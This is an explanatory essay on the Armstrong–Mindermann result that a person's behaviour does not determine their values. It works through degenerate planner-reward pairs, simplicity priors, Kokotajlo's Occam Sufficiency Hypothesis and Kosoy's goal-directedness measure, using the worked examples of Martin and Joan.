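Results like these are called No Free Lunch theorems, and the usual way around them is a simplicity prior. For example, data alone can never show that a string of 0001 repeated 2,500 times will continue in the same way, but a simplicity prior favors that continuation because it has a shorter description than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out silly planners, because they are among the simplest.

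They build three degenerate decompositions out of the policy π:

- The *indifferent planner* p_π outputs π for every reward function. Its partner is the reward function 0, which scores everything zero.
- The *greedy planner* p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so p_g(R)(s) = argmax_a R(s, a). Its partner is R_π, which gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to every other action.
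- The *anti-greedy planner* −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π.

For any planner p, the planner −p maps a reward function R to the policy that p produces for −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). Negating both the planner and the reward function therefore leaves the policy unchanged.

We can write all of these out for Martin in a vocabulary like the one for Joan's lunches, at 5 bits a word. A planner rule gives the action he takes, and a reward rule gives the action that scores 1, with a score of 0 for the other. In both kinds of rule, staying in is the default where an "if" does not apply. "Zero" scores both actions 0, and "minus" reverses the sign of the scores. (The bit counts are only illustrative.)

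| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Length | Martin, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | "best if reminder stop" | "run stop" | 20 + 10 = 30 bits | He wants to run, but forgets without a reminder |
| Indifferent | "run if reminder stop" | "zero stop" | 20 + 10 = 30 bits | He wants nothing |
| Greedy | "best stop" | "run if reminder stop" | 10 + 20 = 30 bits | He wants exactly what he does |
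| Anti-greedy | "worst stop" | "minus run if reminder stop" | 10 + 25 = 35 bits | He always does what he wants least |
| Negated intended | "worst if reminder stop" | "minus run stop" | 20 + 15 = 35 bits | He hates running, and a reminder makes him choose what he hates |

All five pairs reproduce every one of Martin's evenings. The greedy pair treats his forgetfulness as a preference for staying in whenever his phone is silent, so under this pair he never makes a mistake. Assuming Martin is perfectly rational would not exclude this account. Following π earns the maximum score at every step, so a planner that looked years ahead would choose the same actions.

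### Why these pairs are close to the shortest

A few lines of code are enough to convert any planner and reward function into one of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann break the conversion into six *basic operations*. They apply a planner to its reward function to get the policy, wrap a policy as a planner that ignores its input, and turn a policy into a reward function that scores 1 for following it. They also attach the zero reward to a planner, attach the greedy planner to a reward function, and put a minus sign in front of both halves of a pair. Chained together, these give

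(p, R) → π → p_π → (p_π, 0)

and

(p, R) → π → R_π → (p_g, R_π) → (−p_g, −R_π).

Each step is a short program in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop over the actions and a comparison. A language L is *c-reasonable* if none of the three conversions, nor negation on its own, ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits:

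K_L(F(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and each of the four operations F.

The number c can't be negative. Negating a pair twice gives back the original, so negation can't shorten every pair.

By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs in a c-reasonable language are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits π. This is because converting the shortest pair into (p_π, 0) adds at most c bits, as does converting it into the greedy or anti-greedy pair. In Martin's table, the shortest pairs take 30 bits and the longest degenerate pair takes 35, so c = 5 would cover the pairs listed there.

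Dividing a person into stable aims and stable quirks may well save bits, but this doesn't separate values from biases, because a degenerate pair can use the same savings. The indifferent planner for a chess player doesn't have to contain a table of moves. It can contain a search procedure and the instruction "win the game", then compute the move and play it while the official reward function remains zero. Any compact account of a person's real aims can be put inside a planner in this way.

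How much Proposition 7 proves depends on the size of c. A reviewer of the submitted version, in which a constant C played a similar role, asked for upper bounds on it because the result weakens exponentially as C grows. The published paper rebuilt the argument around c-reasonable languages but still does not quantify c, requiring only that it be "intuitively low enough". The proposition allows the intended pair to be up to c bits shorter than the degenerate ones, and so up to 2^c times more probable under a simplicity prior. That factor is 32 for c = 5 and about 10^15 for c = 50. Concluding that a simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair also requires the claim that the intended pair is longer, which remains a conjecture.

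### Reversed values are about as simple

Proposition 8 compares the intended pair with its own negative. In a c-reasonable language, for any pair (p, R) that fits π,

|K_L(−p, −R) − K_L(p, R)| ≤ c.

Negating a pair adds at most c bits, and negating it again restores the original, so the two pairs differ in length by at most c bits. Both fit the policy perfectly, so however long we observe Martin, simplicity can favour one over the other by a factor of at most 2^c.

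In the table, the negated pair is 5 bits longer than the intended one, so a simplicity prior makes it 32 times more probable that Martin wants to run than that he hates it. However, this advantage comes from the vocabulary. The reward function "stay stop" gives staying in a score of 1 and running a score of 0, so it ranks the two actions in the same order as "minus run". Pairing it with the planner "worst if reminder stop" takes 30 bits, the same as the intended pair.

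The negated planner is perverse, because a reminder makes Martin do whatever he likes least. One could forbid perverse planners, though that would be an assumption about planners which simplicity does not supply. And opposite values do not always require a perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one holding, the two remaining tens, would let Bob beat her. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet each version of Alice is acting sensibly on her own estimate. (In practice, we would watch what she does when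 she knows Bob's cards. The authors reply that people who interpret each other like this are already making a great many assumptions.)

### Contrived languages and slow programs

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that neither proposition applies to a language designed to give the intended pair the name "0", because such a language is not c-reasonable for any small c. But designing one seems to require already knowing which pair is intended.

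A different way out would be to count computing time as well as length, since some degenerate pairs are short but slow. To find the action that R_π scores 1, the greedy planner has to run π again for each available action. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that charge for this. If ℓ(p) and ℓ(R) are the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and t is the time it takes to run one on the other, the measures are

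Kt = min [ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + log t] and KT = min [ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + t].

Neither measure removes the indifferent pair, because its planner doesn't use the reward function and so runs about as fast as π itself. The greedy pair is slower. With Martin's two actions, the doubled running time adds only one bit to Kt, but it can add much more to KT. A shortcut avoids this if the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner checks whether that code has the form "run π and score 1 for a match", and if so runs π once and copies the result. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs then take only slightly longer than π by either measure. This is the paper's Proposition 10, which comes with a proof sketch.

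The appendix also discusses limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. This doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs. But one can make a balanced pair by mixing degenerate ones, so that on weekdays Martin wants nothing and at weekends he wants to do exactly what he does. The mixture may not be the simplest balanced pair, but the authors see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler.

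They conclude that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, but their proofs cover only a handful of measures. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post on the subject for a series about value learning, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every regularisation technique used in machine learning. He still took the proof as a sign that those techniques would fail too.

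### Is the sensible decomposition really longer?

Conjecture 9 states that in a reasonable language, no sensible decomposition of a human policy is close to the minimum length. A decomposition is "sensible" if it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. The authors don't define the term formally, since a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

The early version presented this claim as a theorem with a strong condition attached. It defined a function B that measures, in each state, how far the action a person takes falls short of the best immediate reward:

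B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a).

For the indifferent and greedy pairs B is 0 everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. If the intended pair's B is complicated even given π, the intended pair must contain more information than π, and so be longer than the degenerate pairs. The theorem required the extra information to exceed 5C bits, where C is a constant that bounds the number of bits needed for the various conversions. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission called this a strong, unjustified assumption and suspected that the 5 was there to make the proof work. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score, but the published paper replaces the theorem with the conjecture.

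The condition fails for Martin. On the intended account, B is −1 on exactly the evenings he stays in, so anyone who knows his policy can work out B directly from it. This is why the intended pair takes no more bits than the indifferent and greedy pairs. If the conjecture is true, it is because real people are much more complicated than Martin.

The first argument for the conjecture is that biases involve a great deal of numerical detail. Armstrong and Mindermann take the example of anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement. In an experiment that they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible decomposition has to state how strong the effect is, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to give figures for this particular person rather than for the average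 participant. From a sensible pair one can compute the regret in every state, and all those numbers take up space. For the degenerate pairs the regret is trivial: 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair. (A footnote in the paper gives −1, but by the paper's own definition of regret the sign should be positive.)

A small change to Martin's case shows how such detail could matter. Suppose a sensible account of him has to include how bad a missed run is for him, on a scale with 32 levels. That adds one word to the intended pair, which grows to 35 bits while the indifferent and greedy pairs stay at 30.

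But most of a bias's numerical detail shows up in behaviour. The policy specifies what a person would pay for chocolate after seeing any number, so every decomposition, even a degenerate one, has to encode the anchoring effect. Only details that the policy leaves open can make the sensible pair longer than the rest, such as how bad it is for the person to miss a run, or what price they "really" think the chocolate is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the key question is whether such details do make it longer, and their second argument addresses this.

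The argument is that judgements about what is rational depend on who makes them. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In research on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions in a survey can alter how people describe their own values. A particular decomposition of Martin therefore includes information about whoever produced it, such as their culture, their personality and how they were asked. Martin's policy contains none of this information, so including it must add bits to the description.

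This seems to be the best of the three arguments, but it applies more directly to a typical sensible decomposition than to the shortest one. If there were 1,024 sensible ways to decompose Martin, naming one at random would take 10 bits, but the simplest might take fewer. The authors also observe that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The more assumptions people share, the fewer bits it takes to choose among sensible decompositions, but the shared assumptions still have to be stated somewhere.

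The third argument is that nobody has found a simple rule for getting from a policy to a sensible decomposition, even after thousands of years of studying human rationality. Philosophers have proposed methods such as John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which one adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider all of these methods underdefined and disputed. The economists' theory of *revealed preference* is more explicit, because it assumes that people choose rationally and infers their preferences from their choices. For Martin, it gives something like the greedy pair, in which he genuinely prefers the sofa on every evening without a reminder. Armstrong and Mindermann object that someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal does not necessarily want to fail.

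They describe this history as indicative rather than as proof, and even that may be too strong. No general method can find the shortest program for a given output, so a short rule could exist even if everyone who has looked for it has failed to find it.

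## Do the objections to this result succeed?

The objections don't refute the theorems, but they do expose a gap in the case against simplicity. That case depends on the unproved conjecture that the intended pair has a longer description than the degenerate ones. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission expected the central claim to hold but thought it needed more rigorous support. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, later focused on this gap in a detailed reply, and Armstrong answered him at length.

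### Would the same argument rule out physics?

Kokotajlo first objects that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π and the same kind of degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that E happens, or they could be all of E, with laws that do nothing. Either version can specify E by the shortest way of generating it, so neither is much longer than the true physics.

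The arguments for Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture also apply to the laws of nature. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the sequence of events alone lacks, and physicists have looked for them for centuries without finishing. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to them.

Kokotajlo argues that science also deals with events that never happened. This is a reply to those who might object that physicists only want predictions, and that all these solutions predict the same events. For example, to work out whether a nuclear war would have followed if a government had posted its launch codes on the internet, we usually change the initial conditions, keep the laws and derive the result. With the void and its single law, changing the initial conditions makes no difference, because the law produces E regardless, so we would conclude that posting launch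 codes is harmless.

The analogy with physics holds for the degenerate pairs, but it is weaker on the evidence available for choosing between them. A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply pointed out that the laws of physics map events to events, so the history of the universe contains an enormous number of their inputs and outputs. Physicists can also drop a ball from a new height and see what happens. A planner maps reward functions to policies, and for each person we see only one policy and no reward function. To experiment on the planner of Martin, who runs only when his phone reminds him, we would have to give him different wants and watch what he did. The closest practical substitute is probably to pay him for winning a game, but this reveals his planner only if we assume that he wants the money.

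In Armstrong's version of the contrast, a physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power could finish predicting the world, but someone with the same advantages who wanted to know Martin's values would have his complete policy and would still have to choose how to decompose it. Kokotajlo replied that the physicist would have to choose a decomposition too, if the question was about the launch codes. Another commenter thought the physicist could avoid the choice by adding the imagined event to the record and using the best available predictor to work out what comes next. Armstrong eventually suggested that the analogy was not helping them much.

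The comparison with physics does show that simplicity isn't discredited just because the absurd pairs are *nearly* the shortest, since physical theories also have absurd rivals that are only slightly longer. The case against simplicity therefore depends on the conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the absurd ones.

### If the intended pair is the shortest

Kokotajlo's other objection is to that conjecture. His *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Every degenerate pair has to contain the policy π, and the indifferent planner, for instance, is a wrapper around it. If the shortest way to write π is "apply the intended planner to the intended reward function", then the intended pair is inside the wrapper, and the degenerate pair is longer by the length of the wrapper. A search that tried the shortest descriptions first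 would then reach the intended pair before any degenerate one.

The theorems are compatible with this, because they don't identify the shortest pair.

A small difference in length can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits, a wrapper takes 20, and reversing the signs in a pair takes 10. Under the hypothesis, the intended pair also takes a million bits. Under the conjecture, it takes more, say 1,000 bits more, because it has to record which of the person's habits are mistakes.

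| Pair | Length under the hypothesis | Length under the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1,000,000 bits | 1,001,000 bits |
| Negated intended | 1,000,010 bits | 1,001,010 bits |
| Indifferent | 1,000,020 bits | 1,000,020 bits |

A simplicity prior makes the intended pair about a million times more probable than the indifferent one under the hypothesis, but makes the indifferent pair 2^980 times more probable under the conjecture. The intended pair's length differs by only a tenth of a percent between the two columns. This is why Kokotajlo rejects the argument from the complexity of human biases. The intended pair can be enormously complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because the policy is enormously complicated too.

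Kokotajlo claims only that Armstrong and Mindermann have not refuted the hypothesis. He doesn't believe it himself, and he suspects that simplicity is insufficient for other reasons. He expects better theories of the mind to explain behaviour with many components, which will not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on, and the answer might depend on philosophy. He also thinks that a prior that counts running time may suit a finite mind better than one that counts only length. Armstrong replied that the paper's appendix covers running time. But the appendix extends only the claim that degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, so the version of the hypothesis that counts running time also remains open.

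### Does knowing the biases take extra bits?

Armstrong agreed that there is much stronger formal support for the degenerate pairs being close in length than for the intended pair being longer. The three named degenerate pairs did not worry him much, because two bits of information are enough to pick the intended pair out of the four. He was more concerned about near-copies of the degenerate pairs. For example, Martin might want to do exactly what he does, except on Thursdays, when he wants to run but forgets. This account is not one of the three, and it is barely longer than the greedy pair. Excluding each near-copy takes more information, and Armstrong thinks that by the time we had excluded them all, we would have specified the intended pair by hand.

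That is a serious problem if the near-copies are shorter than the intended pair. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, the near-copies are longer because they must also contain the policy, so the search never reaches them. Armstrong therefore needed a separate reason to think that the intended pair is long.

His reason was a version of the argument from B, the early paper's measure of how far a person's actions fall short. For the intended pair, B is a large, irregular table of facts about bias, such as that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for better chocolate is not.

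Armstrong compared the pairs to two compressed files. The first unzips to a picture and perhaps a small blank image. The second unzips to the same picture and another that is large and detailed. Unless the shared picture determines the detailed one, the second file has to be bigger.

The same argument in symbols uses π* for the shortest program that generates the policy. Up to a constant,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π*),

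where K(B | π*) is the number of further bits it takes to produce the table once we have π*. The inequality holds because a short program can compute both the policy and the table from the pair. If K(B | π*) is large, the intended pair is much longer than the policy, and so much longer than the degenerate pairs.

Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, π* *is* the intended planner applied to the intended reward function. Anyone who has that program can take out the two parts and compute the table, so K(B | π*) is only a few bits. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the table, but said that the claim needs support and that the failure to find such a way so far is evidence against it.

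The failure is weak evidence at best, because the hypothesis supplies a simple rule, which is to find the shortest program for the policy and split it at the boundary between the planner and the reward function. Nobody can carry out this rule for a human being, so we would expect thousands of years of failure whether or not the rule gives the right answer.

Kokotajlo's other argument on this point is less convincing. He observed that every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy. Similarly, the phrase "20 digits of 9s" is shorter than the number it describes but also contains the spelling of the word "digits". Armstrong answered that he was counting what a description outputs, not what it contains. A program for the policy outputs only the policy, while a decomposition outputs a planner and a reward function, and the program may have no part that corresponds to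 either.

The remaining question is whether the shortest program for human behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. If it does, recovering them takes almost no extra bits. If it is organised in some other way, dividing it into a planner and a reward function takes more. One commenter would be astonished to find that people have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. Kokotajlo expects many components, which also suggests some other organisation, but neither of them offered a measurement.

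### How likely is the shortest pair to be the right one?

The same commenter put the doubt in terms of probability. Suppose N decompositions, including the correct one, have about the same length. If correctness is unrelated to small differences in length, the chance that the correct one is also the shortest is 1/N, which is close to zero when N is large.

Kokotajlo replied that anyone can add a small twist to a theory T to get a theory T* of similar length. But a search for the shortest theory will not settle on T*, because T* is T plus something extra, which makes it slightly longer. If the existence of theories like T* were a fatal problem, he argued, simplicity would fail in every field.

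This is a good answer for rivals built out of the intended pair, but not all rivals are. Neither the sociable Joan nor the fearful Joan contains the other, so the true account need not be the shorter one. The commenter's argument applies to rivals of this kind, although 1/N is only a rough guide because it assumes that brevity and correctness are unrelated. The commenter was somewhat inclined to think they are related for the laws of physics, given infinite data, but thought this plainly false for planners and rewards.

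Even if the intended pair is the shortest, that may not be enough when it has many rivals. Suppose a thousand other pairs are each 10 bits longer. A simplicity prior makes each of them 1,024 times less probable than the intended pair, but together they are almost as probable, so the intended pair's probability is just over one half.

The sign flip remains a problem whichever side is right about the intended pair. In the table above, reversing the intended planner and reward function adds 10 bits to the description length in both columns. Under the hypothesis, the intended values are therefore 1,024 times more probable than their opposites, which is enough to act on. However, as in Martin's case, that advantage comes from the choice of description language.

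Kokotajlo also thought that this result proved too much. If simplicity can't separate a pair from its negative, it can't separate any theory from a version with two reversals that cancel out, but simplicity works well in science. Armstrong took that success as a sign that inferring preferences is different.

### When a tie matters

Armstrong explains the difference in a post called *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could favour either. A physicist would reject the angels because they make the theory more complicated, but would lose nothing in practice by keeping them.

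Simplicity can be used to choose between theories that have made the same predictions so far but may differ later, or between theories that will always make the same predictions. Physicists depend on the first use and can ignore the second. Inferring values from a known policy relies entirely on the second, because two decompositions of the same policy always predict the same behavior.

Any decomposition that fits Martin's behavior will do for forecasting his evenings, but a machine meant to help him has to choose among them, because they imply different ways to help. In the discussion of the post, a commenter described a person who drinks coffee every day. On one account, the person would rather drink less but can't wake up without it, so a helpful machine would help them cut down. The commenter also gave the example of heroin. Someone who tried it would be happy and would behave as if they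 wanted more, so a machine might infer that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it. With a suitable model of human error, that inference fits the record just as well as the one we would accept.

Ties can matter in physics too. As the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* showed, someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed. The tie matters to that person, as it does to a machine serving Martin, because each acts on a part of the theory that the evidence can't settle. The same explanation covers Kokotajlo's launch codes. The question about them concerns how the laws and conditions divide, so two theories that match on every actual event can still give different answers.

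Armstrong writes in the post that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, which is more than the paper proves. The theorem shows only that an explanation of this kind is within c bits of the simplest. Proving that it is the simplest requires the conjecture, or something close to it.

### What would bear on the hypothesis

The theorems hold for any policy in a c-reasonable language, so no evidence about people could overturn them. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis and Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture are claims about actual people, so evidence could favour one or the other, even though nobody can compute the description lengths directly.

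Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that if no simple procedure separates preferences from biases, then any quantity that is simple to extract from a policy should usually be a mixture of preferences, beliefs and biases. His example is principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most. Applied to a person's policy, it should produce only mixed components. If a component tracked what people want and was unaffected by their mistakes across many people and situations, that would count against the conjecture that no simple procedure exists. Mixed components would be weaker evidence for the conjecture, since a different simple method might still succeed. In either case, researchers would have to judge the components against some existing idea of what the people wanted.

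Researchers could also measure how much help a learning system needs. They would give it a few labelled cases, such as an instance of anchoring marked as a bias, and test how well it classifies the rest. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labels are enough and a pessimistic one in which the system goes wrong whenever it meets cases unlike the labelled ones. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is more optimistic than either, because it implies that a perfect search for short descriptions would need no labels. If real systems needed only a handful, that would suggest the intended pair contains little extra information. A need for endless corrections would suggest that it contains a lot, although it might also mean that the system was bad at finding short descriptions.

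Armstrong sees some reason for pessimism in the biases themselves. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste preference and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. He also notes that the brain reuses its parts, so that moral preferences about purity, for instance, draw on the machinery of disgust. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, there is no obvious reason to expect a short description to separate biases from preferences where we would.

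Looking inside the agent could provide more direct evidence. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives two possible programs for Alice, the poker player who calls with a full house. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in the hand described, but the first seems to belong to someone who wants the money and the second to someone who wants to lose to Bob. If human brains had a comparable division into estimates and aims, the hypothesis would become more plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we have to know that the variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons are not labelled.

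If two thoughtful people who know Martin equally well divide his behaviour into wishes and mistakes differently, at most one of their divisions can be the single shortest. The more such observers disagree, the less likely it seems that brevity picks out the intended pair, because there may be no single pair that everyone intends.

Researchers could test the hypothesis on a small scale by writing artificial agents with known planners and reward functions. They would then search a limited language for shorter pairs that produce the same behavior, and record how often the intended pair was the shortest. Success would show that the hypothesis can hold for agents built that way, but not whether people are built that way.

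Much of the later work on learning from people relies only on the part of the result that Kokotajlo did not dispute. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the paper for the claim that demonstrations do not, in general, robustly identify rewards. This claim follows from the theorem that any reward function fits any policy. It would hold even if the intended pair were the shortest, because a learner would still need to assume simplicity.

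The survey covers methods that learn a reward function from people's judgements. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that these methods always assume a model of how people form preferences, whether or not the designers state it. A poor model can produce a poor estimate of the reward function. The team tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences the way a chosen model assumes, rather than searching for a model that fits people better.

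## Can a measure of goal-directedness single out a person's utility function?

A measure of goal-directedness can rule out the degenerate and sign-flipped answers, but only by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Even then, several utility functions can get similar scores. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has worked out one such measure in detail. Under her proposal, a utility function is a credible account of a person's values if it has a short description and the person's actions promote it unusually well.

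The basic proposal counts L(p) bits for describing the planner, including every bias in it. Kosoy replaces L(p) with a single number for how well the person does, so nobody has to describe the planner. Joan's misreadings of the price boards lower that number, but they take no bits to state.

### Counting the policies that do as well

The measure compares an agent with policies drawn at random. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define it for an agent G that follows the policy G*. They write it with losses, which an agent wants to keep low. In terms of utility, it is

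g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)],

where π is a random policy drawn from a prior ξ, and U(π) is the utility we should expect if π were in control instead of G*. The probability is the share of random policies that serve U at least as well as the agent does. If one policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits, and each further bit halves the share.

Suppose a random policy chooses between the dishes at each of Joan's hundred lunches by tossing a fair coin, and U counts how many times the cheaper dish is chosen. Joan took the cheaper dish 80 times. About one random policy in 1.8 billion does at least as well, so g is about 31 bits. If she had taken it 50 times, just over half of the random policies would have done at least as well, and g would have been below one bit.

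A high g isn't enough to make a utility function credible, because a function that rewards exactly what Joan did would have the highest g of all. Kosoy therefore weights each utility function by its simplicity as well:

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)] = 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)).

Each extra bit in a utility function's description halves its weight, and each extra bit of g doubles it. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities.

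### Four candidates for Joan

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates everything Joan would do in any situation. The figures here are invented, and a real person would need far more bits. Suppose also that a 50-bit utility function describes what she cares about, and that only a fraction 2^(−80) of random policies serve it as well as she does. The prior over policies is itself a simplicity prior, so a 1,000-bit policy has a probability of about 2^(−1,000).

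| Utility function | K(U) | Share of policies that do as well | g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Joan cares about | 50 bits | 2^(−80) | 80 bits | 2^30 |
| "Do exactly what Joan does" | 1,000 bits | 2^(−1,000) | 1,000 bits | 2^0 |
| Zero for every outcome | 10 bits | 1 | 0 bits | 2^(−10) |
| The negative of what Joan cares about | 50 bits | almost 1 | about 0 bits | about 2^(−50) |

The "do exactly what Joan does" function is the reward half of the greedy pair. Joan satisfies it perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as describing her, so the two terms cancel. The zero function belongs to the indifferent pair. Every policy satisfies it equally well, so Joan's behaviour adds nothing to its score.

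The measure improves most on simplicity alone in distinguishing a utility function from its negative. In Martin's case, simplicity made the intended values at most 32 times more probable than their opposites. Here the intended function is 2^80 times more probable than its negative, and nearly all of that factor comes from how well Joan does. Almost any random policy would score higher on the negated function than hers does. A change of vocabulary that shifted K(U) by ten or twenty bits would make no practical difference.

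Kosoy's proposal is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems because it adds an assumption about planners. A person could, in principle, reliably bring about the outcomes she most dislikes, and under the formula her success would count as evidence that she wants them.

Rewriting the formula as Bayes's rule shows that dividing by the share makes a strong assumption. It roughly amounts to supposing that a person with utility function U is as likely to have a g between 70 and 71 bits as between 0 and 1. Half of all random policies have a g below 1, so if g can run up to 1,000 bits, the assumption implies a chance of about one in a thousand that a person does worse by her own goals than the typical random policy. That may be reasonable for eating, keeping warm and finding friends, but it is less obviously so for goals that people often defeat by their own efforts, such as falling asleep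 or making a good impression.

### When a goal is too easy

The assumption doesn't help with Martin, who runs only when his phone reminds him to. Some evenings he gets a reminder and some he doesn't, so he has four possible policies: always run, never run, run only after a reminder, and run only without one. In the 32-word vocabulary, always running ("run stop") and never running ("stay stop") take 10 bits each, while the two conditional policies take 20 bits each. Under a simplicity prior, always running and never running therefore each have a probability of almost one half.

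If Martin wants to run, always running would serve him better than his own policy, and about half of all random policies do at least as well as his. His g is therefore about 1 bit, the description takes 10 bits, and the weight is 2^(−9). If he wants to stay in, never running would serve him better, and the weight is again 2^(−9). If he wants to do exactly what his phone tells him, only his own policy does so perfectly, and it makes up about 2^(−11) of all random policies. His g is then about 11 bits, the description takes 20 bits, and the weight is also 2^(−9).

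The three accounts tie because achieving either of the simple goals takes no skill. If a ten-bit policy would fully achieve a goal, Martin's failure to follow that policy is strong evidence that he doesn't have the goal.

A wider record of what Martin does would break the tie. Suppose he also enters races, replaces his shoes before they wear out, and moves meetings to keep his evenings free. Few short policies do all of that, and doing it is a poor way to avoid running. The wish to run would gain many bits of g, while the wish to stay in would gain none. The measure is more informative about goals that take many coordinated steps than about single habits that a person could drop at any time.

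### Why the random policies must favour simplicity

The answer depends on what counts as a random policy. Under a uniform prior, every sequence of N yes-or-no choices has probability 2^(−N), and the weight becomes

log₂ weight(U) = N − [K(U) + log₂(number of policies that serve U at least as well)].

The bracketed expression is a two-part code. The model part encodes the utility function, and the data part identifies the person's policy among all policies that serve that function at least as well. With a uniform prior, Kosoy's proposal therefore becomes ordinary description-length minimisation without a planner.

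This works for a hundred lunches. Thrift takes 10 bits to state and another 69 to pick out Joan's choices, so its weight is 2^21. Ordering the cheapest dish unless a friend is present takes 20 bits to state and another 22 to pick out her choices, so its weight is 2^58. A function that rewards exactly the choices on record takes about 49 bits to state, using the shortest code found earlier, and no more to pick out her choices. Its weight is 2^51, which is smaller than the friend rule's by a factor of 2^7.

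The margin disappears in a long record if a fixed program produces all the choices. Suppose the 1,000-bit Joan faces 10,000 yes-or-no choices and gets 4% of them wrong by her own values. The copying function still takes 1,000 bits, and only one policy satisfies it, so its weight is 2^9,000. The function that describes what she cares about takes only 50 bits, but about 2^2,417 policies make no more mistakes than she does, so its weight is 2^7,533, smaller by a factor of 2^1,467. The copying function overtakes it after about 4,000 choices, and the lead keeps growing with more choices.

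Kosoy and Appel recommend a simplicity prior for ξ, which prevents this. However long the record is, the copying function can then gain no more from Joan serving it perfectly than the 1,000 bits needed to state it.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, makes the same point with a related measure. It replaces the share of policies by the length of the shortest one that does at least as well:

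g₀(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

where the minimum is over policies π′ that serve U at least as well as π does. The copying function scores about zero, because the shortest policy that satisfies it is π itself. A fuller version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), also infers what the agent believes and charges for beliefs and goals together. That matters in cases like Alice's poker hand, where opposite goals fit the same call if her beliefs about Bob's cards differ too.

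A simplicity prior limits the weight any utility function U can have, because a program that searches through all policies for the one that best serves U can be very short. It needs only a description of U, which takes K(U) bits, and a fixed number of bits, c, for the search. The search finds a policy at least as good as Joan's, so the share of such policies under the prior is at least about 2^(−K(U) − c). Her g therefore can't exceed K(U) + c, and no utility function can have a weight above 2^c. The weight of 2^30 in the table is possible only if c is at least 30. Since the copying function always has a weight of about 2^0, the intended function can beat it by at most c bits, and c depends on the programming language, not on Joan.

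A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a similar problem for ADAM: some highly capable agents may score low because programs that optimise explicitly are short. Kosoy replied that she knew this and regards the version with unlimited computation as a toy model. A realistic version would count running time as well as length. Exhaustive search is short but extremely slow, so it would no longer limit g to low values. The reply is plausible, but it means the method's success depends on a different measure of complexity from the K in the formula.

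### From the measure to a protocol

Kosoy built the measure into a protocol called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The protocol is meant to let an AI work out whose values to serve and what those values are. It starts from hypotheses about the whole physical world, including which programs are running in it.

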